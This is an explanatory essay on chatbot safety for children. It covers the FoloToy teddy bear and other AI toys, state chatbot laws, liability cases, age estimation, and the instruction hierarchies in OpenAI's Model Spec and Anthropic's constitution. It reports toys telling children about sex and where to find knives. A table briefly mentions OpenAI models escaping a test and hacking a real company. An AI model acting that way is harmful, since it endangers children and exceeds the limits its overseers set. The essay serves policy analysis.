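OpenAI's usage policies required companies building on its models to "keep minors safe" and not to expose them to age-inappropriate sexual or violent content. OpenAI told PIRG that it gives these companies tools for detecting harmful content and monitors activity on its services. Murray and colleagues couldn't establish whether toy makers have to use the tools. OpenAI also confirmed that it doesn't allow children under 13 to use its models, and PIRG asked why other companies could then build children's toys on them.

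After the report came out in November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for "violating our policies," according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and announced a company-wide safety audit. About a week later it resumed sales, saying it had strengthened its moderation and added safety rules through its cloud system.

FoloToy's web page then offered two versions of GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore took this as a sign that the suspension was over. But OpenAI later told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. According to Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, FoloToy may have been misdescribing its product or opened a new account under another name. It could also have been running one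 of the models whose weights OpenAI has published. OpenAI didn't explain the discrepancy.

For the main story in the same article, PIRG signed up as a customer of five developers in 2026. Google, Meta, xAI and OpenAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then made a mock teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in under 15 minutes. Google forbids companies from using its AI in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys on sale that were described as running on Gemini.

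#### Later tests

A year after its first report, PIRG tested seven toys. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), but two other toys failed. A $120 panda from GoLabs gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. A plastic bunny from Alilo, marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. Futurism had reported in 2025 that the bunny, too, was supposed to run on a small OpenAI model. Alilo had promised a rigorous review after the first tests, but PIRG concluded that any changes it made were insufficient.

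Another group's tests suggest that the problem extends beyond a few bad toys. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) rated the category an "unacceptable" risk after testing three popular toys with accounts set to ages 6 to 13. Carley (2026) notes in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* that more than a quarter of the responses were unsuitable for children.

Kumma's improvement is good evidence that a toy maker can fix this kind of failure once it has a strong reason to. Outsiders don't know which model the bear now uses, so they can't tell whether the improvement came from the new filters or a different model.

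### Who could have prevented it?

dri.es argues that several companies may share responsibility for one incident because each controlled a different opportunity to prevent it. Kumma fits this description well.

| Company | What it controlled | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training, customer sign-up, monitoring and access | Ask whether the product was for children, and test or restrict it before sale |
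| Mistral | Training and release of the alternative model | Train the model to answer more cautiously when its instructions describe a child |
| FoloToy | The choice of models, system prompt, filters, length of conversations and decision to sell | Test long conversations, limit the bear's memory and offer only models that passed |
| Online retailers, for similar toys | Product listings | Demand test results, or check the stated age against the settings |

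FoloToy had the most opportunities to catch the problem and could have done so with the least effort. It knew that it was selling a teddy bear, and an hour's conversation with the toy would have revealed it. OpenAI had said publicly in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer, which a small toy maker might not have known. PIRG's researcher R.J. Cross told Landymore that an AI company should at least keep a list of customers who want to make products for children. Keeping one would be easy, and although some customers would lie, a developer that caught one could close the account without proving that the toy was dangerous.

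OpenAI's suspension couldn't have dealt with everything in the report, because the bear was running on Mistral's model when it explained how to light matches. A toy maker that loses one supplier can switch to another or download published model weights.

### Who is the operator in Colorado?

When the toy maker and the developer both have a chance to prevent harm, legislators have to decide which of them must act, and Colorado's legislators gave three different answers in three months.

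The bill as introduced defined an operator as a person that "develops and makes publicly available" a chatbot. OpenAI does both with ChatGPT, but the definition is harder to apply when a toy maker rents OpenAI's model. If writing a system prompt and adding a voice and filters counts as developing the chatbot, the toy maker is the operator. If "develops" means creating the underlying AI, there is no operator, because OpenAI only develops the chatbot and the toy maker only makes it available. Every duty in the bill fell on an operator, so under the second reading nobody would have had to provide a crisis referral.

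The bill also shielded companies further up the chain. It said that nothing in the section created liability for a person that develops an AI system if an operator develops the system into a chatbot. The bill used "develops" for both companies, which suggests that the word wasn't limited to training a model. That makes the gap less likely, but a toy maker facing penalties would still have argued for it. The shield kept the new duties away from the model's developer but didn't block lawsuits under other laws.

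The House deleted the shield and redefined an operator as an entity that makes a chatbot publicly available "or controls access to" one. The bill now clearly covered the toy maker, and it might also have covered the developer. A company that can switch off a toy's access to its model has some control over access to the toy's conversations, as OpenAI showed when it suspended FoloToy. The developer would have argued that it controls access only to a model, and that the chatbot is the finished toy.

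Two weeks later, a Senate committee replaced this wording too. Under its amendment L.019, an operator either develops a chatbot and makes it publicly available or offers one "to a consumer". The Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the enacted law repeats this definition and mentions no shield.

| Version | Toy maker that rents a model | Developer that only sells API access |
|---|---|---|
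| Introduced, February | Operator only if building the product counts as developing it | Not an operator, and shielded |
| House, April | Operator | Arguably an operator, because it can cut off access |
| Senate committee, May | Operator, because it offers the toy to consumers | Probably not an operator |

The final definition closes the original gap for toys. Under it, a tutoring firm that offers families a bought-in chatbot could also be an operator, unless exempt, even though it did none of the technical work. The developer of the rented model has no duties under the act. The argument about outsourcing safety applies here. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes a model in which weak rules that bind only the downstream company lead the developer to cut its own safety efforts by more than that company adds.

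### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Where a statute doesn't cover the developer, an injured person may still be able to sue the developer. The most important American test of this so far began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with the company's chatbots. Garcia also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed technology, money and staff to the product. Character's founders had worked on language models at Google before starting their company, and Google later licensed Character's technology and rehired them.

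One of her claims treated Google as the maker of a component. American product liability law doesn't usually hold a company responsible for supplying a sound part that somebody else builds into a dangerous product. A maker of good brakes doesn't answer for a badly designed car. There are two main exceptions:

- The part is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The supplier takes a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product, and the integration makes that product defective.

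In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the claim, finding that Garcia had adequately alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into Character.AI. She also let product liability claims about the app's design proceed, but distinguished them from claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. The decision mattered because technology companies often argue that product liability does not apply to software, either because software is a service or because its output is speech.

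But the ruling came early in the case, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, as did other families who had sued the same companies. They didn't publish the terms. No jury decided whether a Google model was defective, and no appeal court reviewed the component theory.

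Garcia's argument is also harder to use against an ordinary API seller. She could point to shared people, money and technology, but OpenAI's relationship with a toy maker may consist of a credit card, a standard contract and a stream of messages. That is hardly taking part in the toy's design. A family would probably need to rely on the first exception and show that the model itself was defective. The developer would answer that the model worked well in other toys, and that this toy maker wrote a poor system prompt and added no filter. Curio's better-behaved rocket would support this defence, while OpenAI's own statement about long conversations would help the family.

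### The EU's Product Liability Directive

EU law will soon be clearer on this question. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and each member state must write it into national law. It expressly treats software as a product, including cloud software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

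Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A reply that is tolerable in a chat app for adults may therefore make a toy defective, even if both use the same model. Here the directive accounts for deployment context much better than a rule about the model alone would.

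Suppose the talking toy tells a girl in Germany how to hurt herself, and she does. Her family could claim against the toy maker as the manufacturer of the finished product, and against the model's developer if the model was a defective component that made the toy defective. If both are liable, the family can recover the full amount from either, and the two companies then settle how to split it between themselves. A clause in the toy's terms of service can't remove this right.

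The developer has a defence if the defect came from the toy's overall design or from the toy maker's instructions to the developer. Many disputes would depend on whether this defence applies, with the toy maker arguing that the model should never have given such an answer and the developer blaming the missing filter. Courts can order companies to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Without these rules, a family would be unlikely to find out which layer had failed.

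If the toy maker is outside the EU, the directive also lets the family claim against the importer or, in some cases, a company that stores and ships the toy. This matters for products like Kumma, which FoloToy shipped from China.

But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage. Psychological harm counts if it is medically recognised, so a child who develops a diagnosed disorder may have a claim, but one who has only had an upsetting or sexual conversation probably doesn't. The 1985 rules still apply to bears bought before December 9, and it is unclear whether those rules treat software as a product.

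### Can contracts and lawsuits close the gap?

A major advantage of contract terms over statutes and lawsuits is speed. OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of the report. It didn't have to prove an injury, find a court with authority over a Singapore company or decide whether the bear fitted a state's definition of a chatbot. The terms also apply to customers in every state and country, including those with no chatbot law.

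The weakness of a developer's terms is that only the developer can enforce them, and it earns money from the customers it would have to suspend. A parent can't normally sue a toy maker for breaking its promise to OpenAI. OpenAI says it runs software to detect harm to minors on its API, but it suspended FoloToy only after an outside group bought the company's bear and published what the bear said. The tests of Alilo's bunny and the toys said to use Gemini suggest that bans in a developer's terms often go unnoticed or unenforced. A toy maker that runs published weights on its own computers may have no continuing relationship with the developer to cut off.

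A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, so the usual objection to liability, that it comes after the harm, is a little unfair. The strength of that reason depends on how much the company could lose. Suppose a better filter would cost a toy maker $50,000, and going without it creates a 5 percent chance of having to pay $2 million. The expected loss is $100,000, so the filter is worth buying. If the company has only $300,000 and no insurance, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss falls to $15,000 and it saves money by leaving the filter out. A large AI developer has enough money to lose the full $2 million, which is a good reason to let injured families sue it as well.

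The objection is stronger where there is no injury that a court would recognise. Kumma's conversations were unacceptable in a child's toy, but as far as anyone knows they gave no one a claim for damages. Under a rule like Colorado's, the state can seek penalties for the output itself, even if no one was injured. The rule also requires the operator to have a crisis procedure from the start, which matters far more for the girl than her family's right to sue later.

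Other proposals would apply before the sale. More than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay in November to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. According to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), California restrictions due on January 1 will pause sales of such toys. A pause protects children from the GoLabs panda before anyone is hurt, but it also blocks sales of the repaired Kumma.

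## How can rules for children work when the user's age is unknown?

Most rules about how chatbots treat minors are harder to apply than a ban on selling chatbot toys. A retailer can follow the ban without knowing who would have used the toy, but the other rules protect particular users, and the operator often doesn't know their ages. In some states, an operator must give a child extra protection only if the child has an account and the operator is nearly sure of the child's age. New York treats every user as a possible minor until the operator has checked their age.

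The rules that cover the 14-year-old's message about harming herself depend less on age than most other rules do. All twelve state laws require a crisis procedure, and Idaho's covers "user prompts regarding suicidal ideation" from anyone. But if the chatbot has also been playing her boyfriend for a month, whether that is lawful usually depends on what the operator knows, or should know, about her age.

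### What the operator has to know

The weakest protection is a duty owed only to children with accounts. In the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2311* (2026), the special protections for children apply to a "minor account holder". The ban on romantic role-play therefore wouldn't protect a girl who used a chatbot without logging in, even if she said she was 14. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition told Transformer that provisions like this are a "technical loophole". Arizona's governor vetoed a later version of the bill in June, but the objections in her message were to its limits on lawsuits, damages and state enforcement, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311*.

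Idaho's act, *Senate Bill No. 1297* (Idaho Legislature, 2026), has the same account limit. Like the Arizona bill, it also counts a person as a minor only if the operator has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the person is under 18. The act therefore protects a child only if the child meets both the account test and the knowledge test. A birth date typed at sign-up would probably meet the knowledge test, but many questions about algebra probably wouldn't. This standard gives operators a reason not to estimate users' ages, since without an estimate they will rarely be certain that a user is a minor.

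Georgia's law makes it harder for operators to avoid their duties by not knowing a user's age. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* applies most of its protections for minors if the operator "knows or reasonably should have known" that a user is a minor, whether or not the user has an account. Many also apply if the operator markets the chatbot to minors, regardless of what it knows about the individual user. This works for a talking toy, whose maker can't see who is using it but knows it is meant for children. Georgia requires an age check only before a user reaches features that may generate sexually explicit content.

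The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), relies even more on the audience. An operator would owe reasonable care to each minor user if it offered its chatbot to the general public or to "any audience reasonably expected to include minors".

Colorado requires operators to use "commercially reasonable methods or generally accepted methods" to estimate the ages of account holders and other users, according to the Colorado General Assembly. The special duties then apply if the operator knows that someone is a minor. The Future of Privacy Forum's comments to the state, *Pre-Rulemaking for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), treat an estimated age as knowledge for this purpose.

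Draft rules in the Colorado Attorney General's *ADMT Chatbot Act Rulemaking* (2026) would stop an operator from relying solely on the age a user gives. The operator would have to test its method of estimating age and reconsider its estimate when new clues appear. Whether the method is commercially reasonable would depend partly on the operator's size and resources. An inconclusive result would neither justify a finding that the user is an adult nor establish that the operator knows the user is a minor, so the draft doesn't fully settle which duties apply in the meantime.

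New York's S9051B applies its protections by default. An operator may not provide any of the law's twelve banned features unless it has used a permitted method to determine that the user isn't a covered minor. Until the attorney general's detailed rules are in force, the New York State Senate's text requires a "reasonable age assurance method" and accepts a user's own statement only if she says she is a minor. The protections cover users who have no account or haven't logged in. An operator can comply without age checks by leaving the features off for everyone.

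New York's law still has a gap because it defines a "covered minor" as a user the operator actually knows to be a minor. If a permitted age check wrongly identifies a 16-year-old as an adult, the operator apparently doesn't break the law by giving her the adult version, at least until it learns she is a minor.

| Law or bill | When the protections for minors apply | A child who hasn't logged in |
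|---|---|---|
| Arizona's House bill | She has an account, and the operator knows or is reasonably certain of her age | Not covered by them |
| Idaho | The same two conditions | Not covered by them |
| Georgia | The operator knows or should know her age, or, for many duties, markets the chatbot to minors | Covered if either condition is met |
| Colorado | The operator knows she is a minor, and it must estimate her age | The operator must estimate her age too |
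| New York's S9051B | Automatically, until a permitted check clears her | Covered |

### How ChatGPT estimates age

Age assurance includes several quite different methods. A user can state her age, show an official document, or let software estimate her age from her face. Software can also infer her age from her behaviour without a document, if it has enough behaviour to observe.

ChatGPT first uses behaviour to estimate a user's age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that combines the user's stated age with how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active and how their use changes over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics they talk about. These signals are linked to an account, so much less information is available when someone hasn't logged in.

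OpenAI moves an eligible account into ChatGPT for Teens if its system predicts that the user is a minor. That version has extra safeguards against sexual, romantic and violent role-play, among other things. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that it also avoids implying that the chatbot has feelings. The age prediction can override the birth date the user gave, and it can change later. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age.

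An adult mistakenly placed in the under-18 version can verify her age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, an official document or both, depending on the country. Persona tells OpenAI the result and may share her birth date, but doesn't share the selfie or document. Once she verifies her age, OpenAI stops running age predictions on her account.

Neither OpenAI page gives an error rate. The best public figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the system classified minors as adults in about 12 percent of cases. OpenAI had about 100 million weekly users under 18, so at that rate the system would have treated roughly 12 million minors as adults. The report appeared before ChatGPT for Teens launched in August 2026, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

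The figure also covers only minors mistaken for adults. A classifier could avoid that mistake entirely by labelling every user a minor. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system has put some adults into teen mode, but OpenAI hasn't published how often this happens, so outsiders can't judge how good the system is.

### Why many of the flagged users are adults

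Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10 percent are minors. Its classifier correctly flags 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults.

| | Flagged as minors | Classed as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |

The classifier misses 10,000 minors and flags 45,000 adults. It wrongly flags only one adult in twenty, but adults outnumber minors nine to one, so a third of the 135,000 users it flags are adults.

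The same result would create different duties in each state. A flag means a two-thirds chance that the user is a minor, and an operator in Idaho could plausibly argue that this falls short of "reasonable certainty". It would then owe the special duties only to flagged users for whom it had better evidence. In Colorado, if an estimate counts as knowledge, it would owe the duties to all 135,000 flagged users. In New York, it would start with the features off for all 1,000,000 users. If the classifier met the state's standard, the operator could turn them on for the 865,000 users classed as adults, including the 10,000 minors the classifier missed.

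The same classifier's flags would be right much more or less often in a product with a different share of minors. If only 2 percent of users were minors, as might be true of an assistant for accountants, about 73 percent of the people it flagged would be adults. If half the users were minors, that figure would fall to about 5 percent. To tell how often a flag will be right, a regulator therefore needs to know the share of users who are minors as well as the classifier's error rates.

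An operator can adjust the classifier to miss fewer minors, but the classifier will then normally flag more adults. The operator can also let flagged adults verify their ages. If two-thirds of the 45,000 did so, 15,000 would remain in the teen version, some because they didn't want to submit a selfie.

New York may make these figures legally important. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state's proposed age-assurance rules for social media set accuracy benchmarks instead of relying only on a list of approved methods. S9051B lets operators use methods that those rules permit. The forum supports flexible standards partly because operators under a federal children's privacy law mostly kept to methods that regulators had already approved, even as those methods became outdated.

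### The phone may know, but the model may not

A phone often has better information about its owner's age than a chatbot does, because a parent may have entered a birth date when setting it up. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-051 requires companies to pass some of this information on. The Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* describes the process in three steps:

1. The operating system's provider collects the user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account on the device.
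2. It turns the answer into an age range that it can share with apps.
3. The app's developer requests that range when the user downloads and launches the app, and uses it to comply with the law unless it has reliable evidence of a different age.

The "developer" in this law is the company that makes the app, which for a chatbot is usually the operator. The signal therefore reaches the homework company or the messaging company, but the summary mentions no duty to pass it to the company that trained the model. An operator that rents a model could put the age range in the system prompt, or use it outside the model to switch on a filter. If it does neither, the model receives only the girl's messages.

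Companies have some good reasons not to pass a child's age along. Each additional company that receives it could misuse or lose it, and an operator can often comply with the law without passing the age to the model. Some companies also have bad reasons. Idaho's chatbot act creates no liability for a model's developer when another company's chatbot breaks the rules, and Georgia's has a similar clause, so these acts give developers little reason to ask their customers who their users are.

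The signal can also be wrong. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-051* defines the user as "the primary user of a device", so a girl who borrows her father's tablet may look like an adult. The talking toy has a similar problem if its owner sets it up through an app, because the phone will probably be a parent's. According to *SB26-051*, an operating system provider that makes a good-faith effort to comply isn't liable for an erroneous signal. The attorney general's draft chatbot rules would require operators to use these signals but forbid them to "willfully disregard" reliable evidence that contradicts the signals. A toy maker that sells the bear for children could hardly rely on a signal that describes the parent.

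Other states may not follow Colorado. California's Department of Justice has proposed accepting age ranges from app stores as adequate evidence under the state's social media law, which would spare companies from collecting the same information twice. Arizona's vetoed bill, by contrast, stated that nothing in it could require an operating system or app store to check ages for a chatbot operator.

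### Privacy and free speech

Bagchi, of the Chamber of Progress trade group, told Transformer that "there's no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive". OpenAI partly agrees. In 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, the company calls its approach a "privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff".

The objection is strongest against checks that use official documents. Someone who wants to ask about a pregnancy or a drinking problem may not want her name linked to the conversation, even if the operator promises to keep the two separate. Lawmakers have tried to reduce this intrusion by limiting what operators can demand and how long they can keep it. New York requires more than one method, including at least one that either needs no official document or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Operators may use information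 collected for the check only for that purpose, and must delete it immediately afterwards unless another law requires them to keep it. Persona's retention period of up to seven days may be too long under that rule, which takes effect in January.

A better technical answer is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets a user prove that she is over 18 without revealing anything else about herself. Colorado's draft lists such proofs among the generally accepted methods. Because of them, Bagchi's claim is too strong about what the operator learns. But somebody still has to verify the user's age beforehand, and people without suitable documents may not be able to get a proof.

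Estimating age from behaviour avoids the need for identity documents, but it requires analysing conversations that may be very private. Under Colorado's draft, operators are expected to collect only the data they need, but also to notice if a user keeps discussing high school or describes herself as the child in arguments with a parent. Operators already process these messages to answer them, so the additional intrusion lies mostly in using them to judge the user's age, which is still less intrusive than demanding a passport.

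*Comments for the Record on Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026), by the technology industry group NetChoice, also raises concerns about free expression. An age check can discourage adults from reading or writing lawful things, and a wrong estimate can block them directly. A chatbot in teen mode might refuse to help an adult novelist with a violent scene. The usual reply is that she can verify her age, but that brings back the privacy objection. I think the free-expression argument is much weaker against a rule that stops a chatbot from claiming to be human, because the novelist can still get the same information and write the same book.

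Arizona's legislators took the privacy objection further than most. Unless federal law required it, their final bill barred operators from making access depend on a "digital identification system", which included facial age estimation as well as official documents. The bill's requirements also couldn't be used to support a system that tracked any of an account holder's online activity, which might have ruled out much age estimation based on behaviour. Operators could still have asked users their ages, but children could have lied.

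### Giving every user the same protection

An operator doesn't need to know anyone's age if the rule protects everyone. Washington prohibits chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, as Tobey and colleagues explain, whereas several other states prohibit such claims only to minors. In the example above, a universal rule would also protect the 10,000 minors the classifier missed.

Applying a restriction to everybody would affect all 900,000 adults in the example, compared with the 45,000 flagged by the classifier. It would restrict 855,000 more adults to cover 10,000 more children, or about 86 adults for each additional child. If the rule forbids a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, this hardly matters, because adults lose almost nothing of value. If it bans romantic role-play, many adults lose something they chose and may be paying for. New York's limit on remembering health information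 would burden adults in a different way, since an adult with diabetes may want her assistant to remember that information.

In Arizona's final bill, senators extended the disclosure rule and the measures against sexual content, originally limited to minors, to all account holders. They also added a measure against encouraging self-harm. Adults with accounts would have faced limits on sexual images that the House had written for children. A child who hadn't logged in would have received none of these protections, because they still depended on having an account.

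## What would a model need to know to behave according to its context?

A model doesn't need to know anything about a user to follow a rule that protects every user. Rules about romance, medicine or memory are harder to follow, because the right behaviour often depends on facts that aren't in the user's message. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that models often lack such facts. That is true of many products today, but usually somebody has the facts and could give them to the model in a sentence or two.

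### Six kinds of fact

The failures of toys, teen chatbots and AI agents suggest six kinds of fact that a model would need.

| Fact | A case where it matters | Who holds it | How it could reach the model | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the operator is and what the product is for | Kumma, a teddy bear on a general-purpose model, discussed sex | The operator, and the developer if it asks at sign-up | System prompt | A companion app calls itself a homework tool |
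| The access channel | A toy has no screen to show a helpline number | The operator, and partly the developer | System prompt, or a label the developer adds | A customer resells its access to another company |
| Who the user probably is, and the evidence | A plush toy for three-year-olds gave a crisis reply about self-harm | A parent, school, phone or operator | System prompt, label, or clues in the conversation | A girl borrows her father's tablet, or lies |
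| Which tools are connected, and whether their effects are real | OpenAI's models got out of a test and hacked a real company | Whoever set up the tools | Tool descriptions | A supposedly closed test has an internet connection |
| Which law applies | New York limits a chatbot's memory of a minor's health, without California's safety exception | The operator's lawyers | A specific instruction in the system prompt | The user is travelling, or the lawyers misread an exemption |
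| What other safeguards exist | ChatGPT's alerts failed to reach parents | The operator and the developer | System prompt and tool results | The alert is broken, or nobody reads it |

A fact about the user is more useful to a model if the system prompt also includes how the operator knows it. "The user is 30" is much more reliable if the operator checked her passport than if she typed in a birth date. If the system prompt omits this, the model has no good way to weigh the stated age against a later remark about her ninth-grade teacher, which could suggest she is much younger.

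False information is most dangerous when it leads a model to lift a restriction. Anthropic tells its model, Claude, to be warier of requests to unlock behaviour than of requests to be more careful. New York's chatbot law similarly accepts a user's own statement of her age only if she says she is a minor. The greater risk is that a child poses as an adult and gains access to things she shouldn't have, since an adult who poses as a child mostly loses access.

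Tools raise the same issue. An agent can safely delete files on a disposable test machine, but the same command on someone's own computer could do serious damage. OpenAI recommends that operators describe each tool well enough for the model to tell these cases apart. It also tells the model to assume that its actions have real side effects unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since the direct effects must be real too. The default makes sense because wasting some time in a test is better than risking damage to somebody's business. But it doesn't protect against an operator wrongly telling the model that it is in a simulation.

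The law is the hardest of the six to give a model as a plain fact. A model that knows only that a user is in Idaho can't work out whether the state's chatbot act covers her clinic's chatbot, because that depends on how the vendor markets it and how a court reads the word "client". The operator's lawyers have to decide, and then write an instruction the model can follow. The user's location still matters under OpenAI's approach, because if local law makes the model leave out something that OpenAI's rules would allow, the model should tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

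How much a model has to do to prevent misuse depends on what other safeguards are in place. Anthropic tells Claude that it isn't the only safeguard, because the company and its operators often have their own. That is fair for Claude's own app, but it may be badly wrong for a cheap toy with a model built in. A model that relies on a filter nobody installed could be more dangerous than one that assumes there is no filter.

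### How OpenAI ranks instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority. From the top, the levels in the October 2025 version are:

1. *Root*: fixed rules in the Model Spec and its detailed policies, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. *System*: other rules from OpenAI, which it can vary by product or by the user's age.
3. *Developer*: instructions from the company that builds on the API, which is usually the operator.
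4. *User*: instructions from the person using the product.
5. *Guideline*: weak defaults that context alone can displace. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate displaces the default against swearing.

Web pages, files, tool results and quoted text have no authority unless an instruction at one of these levels gives them some.

Each rule in the Model Spec also has one of these labels, so anyone can look up what an operator may change. The rule against gratuitously insulting people has the user label, so an operator could build an app that roasts its customers. An operator can also narrow the product. In one of OpenAI's examples, the assistant in a recipe app turns down a request for sports news. But the ban on encouraging self-harm is a root rule and the restriction on erotica is a system rule, so an operator can't remove either. In another example, a system-level message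 announces a "safety testing mode" with no safety policies, and the model should still refuse to write a sexual story about a high-school student.

The October 2026 revision kept this order but, as Mowshowitz points out, weakened one rule by moving the general duty to control side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. The levels therefore describe OpenAI's aims, and a given model may behave differently.

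A ranking determines whose instructions the model should follow, but it doesn't settle what the model should believe about its situation. The revision deals with part of that in a new section on context. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the section, lists several of its principles:

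- The model shouldn't use a memory merely because it is available. It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the memory is out of date, means something else or would reach the wrong audience.
- A request made once, in one setting, isn't a lasting preference unless the user says so.
- A preference that the model has inferred never overrides an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level.
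- If a guess could be costly, the model should ask. An agent that normally pays bills automatically should check with the user when a supplier's bank details have changed.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds a related limit. A user can ask the model to argue for one side of a question, but the model shouldn't take that side just because it thinks she wants to hear it. These limits apply to inferences about what a user wants and don't prevent the model from acting on evidence about a fact, such as signs that the user is 14.

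The first principle on the list favours using what the girl said about self-harm on Monday when she asks about household medicines on Tuesday. New York's law appears to forbid this when the user is a minor, so the model needs both good judgment and instructions about the law.

### How Anthropic ranks them

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, names three "principals", meaning parties whose instructions Claude should take into account: Anthropic, the operators who build on its API, and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but users have some protections that operators can't override.

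Claude should treat an operator like a fairly trusted employer. It should follow an odd or restrictive instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, even an unstated one, and give the operator less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm increases. Operators can change Claude's defaults within the usage policies, confine it to certain tasks, and widen or narrow what users may change, but they can't give users more permissions than operators have.

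An operator can't turn Claude against the people using it. Whatever the system prompt contains, Anthropic wants Claude to tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and to direct them to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. Claude also shouldn't deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human. An operator may tell Claude to avoid emotionally difficult subjects, but if a user's life may be in danger, Claude should still tell them where to get help.

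The two companies differ more in method than in results. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision may have widened the gap. A regulator who wants to know whether a toy maker can switch off a behaviour can often find the answer in OpenAI's labels. With Claude, she would more often have to predict whether the model would judge the toy maker's reason legitimate. But a model with good judgment may cope better with a product nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

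Anthropic can also give Claude supplementary guidelines on subjects like medical advice or connected tools. These often contain what the company calls "detailed knowledge or context that Claude doesn't have by default". Anthropic can use them to pass on what it has learned from many deployments, but Claude can't learn from them who is holding a particular toy.

### When there is no system prompt

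Anthropic tells Claude that if there is no system prompt, somebody is probably using the API directly, and Claude should act as a good general collaborator for that audience. This is a sensible guess because many such people are programmers trying something out, but it would be wrong for a toy whose maker forwards children's questions without a system prompt.

In OpenAI's best-known example, by contrast, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, and no operator has given any instructions. The recommended answer avoids a flat "no", partly because a parent may be listening with a child. However, OpenAI doesn't want the model to treat every unknown user as a child. By default, the model should assume that users mean well and have roughly the goals of an average, reasonable person. The tooth fairy is an easy case because an adult loses almost nothing from a gentle answer.

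### OpenAI's rules for under-18s

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a separate set of principles for ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17. According to the copy of the text on CSDN, a Chinese website for programmers, these are root rules. Among other things, the model must not:

- engage in immersive romantic role-play with a teenager, even if the same scene would be allowed between adults
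- take part in first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if it isn't explicit
- encourage restrictive diets, including some that it could discuss with an adult
- teach a minor to hide unsafe behaviour from trusted caregivers

It should also remind teenagers that it isn't human, and encourage them to turn to family, friends and local professionals.

A conversation can carry extra data about its purpose, which the system can use to tell the model to follow the under-18 rules. The model then doesn't have to work out by itself when those rules apply. This is safer than relying on the conversation alone, since a user presumably can't change the data by typing that she is 25. But the age estimate behind the data can be wrong.

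The principles are written for ChatGPT, so a homework company or toy maker that builds on the model can't assume they will apply to its users. OpenAI has published other teen safety policies for companies that build their own products, for use with a model that checks content against a written policy. Those policies are also for teenagers, so they don't cover young children who use a talking toy.

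Anthropic's constitution has no comparable set of rules for teenagers. If there are signs that a user is a minor, Claude should lean towards age-appropriate replies, but it shouldn't infer someone's age from weak evidence.

### Behaviour that needs no context

One can tell whether a behaviour depends on context by asking whether any realistic fact about the setting would make the opposite behaviour right. No fact about the operator, the user's age or the local law would make it right to encourage the girl to harm herself. A model can follow the rule against doing so without a system prompt, and neither developer lets operators switch that rule off.

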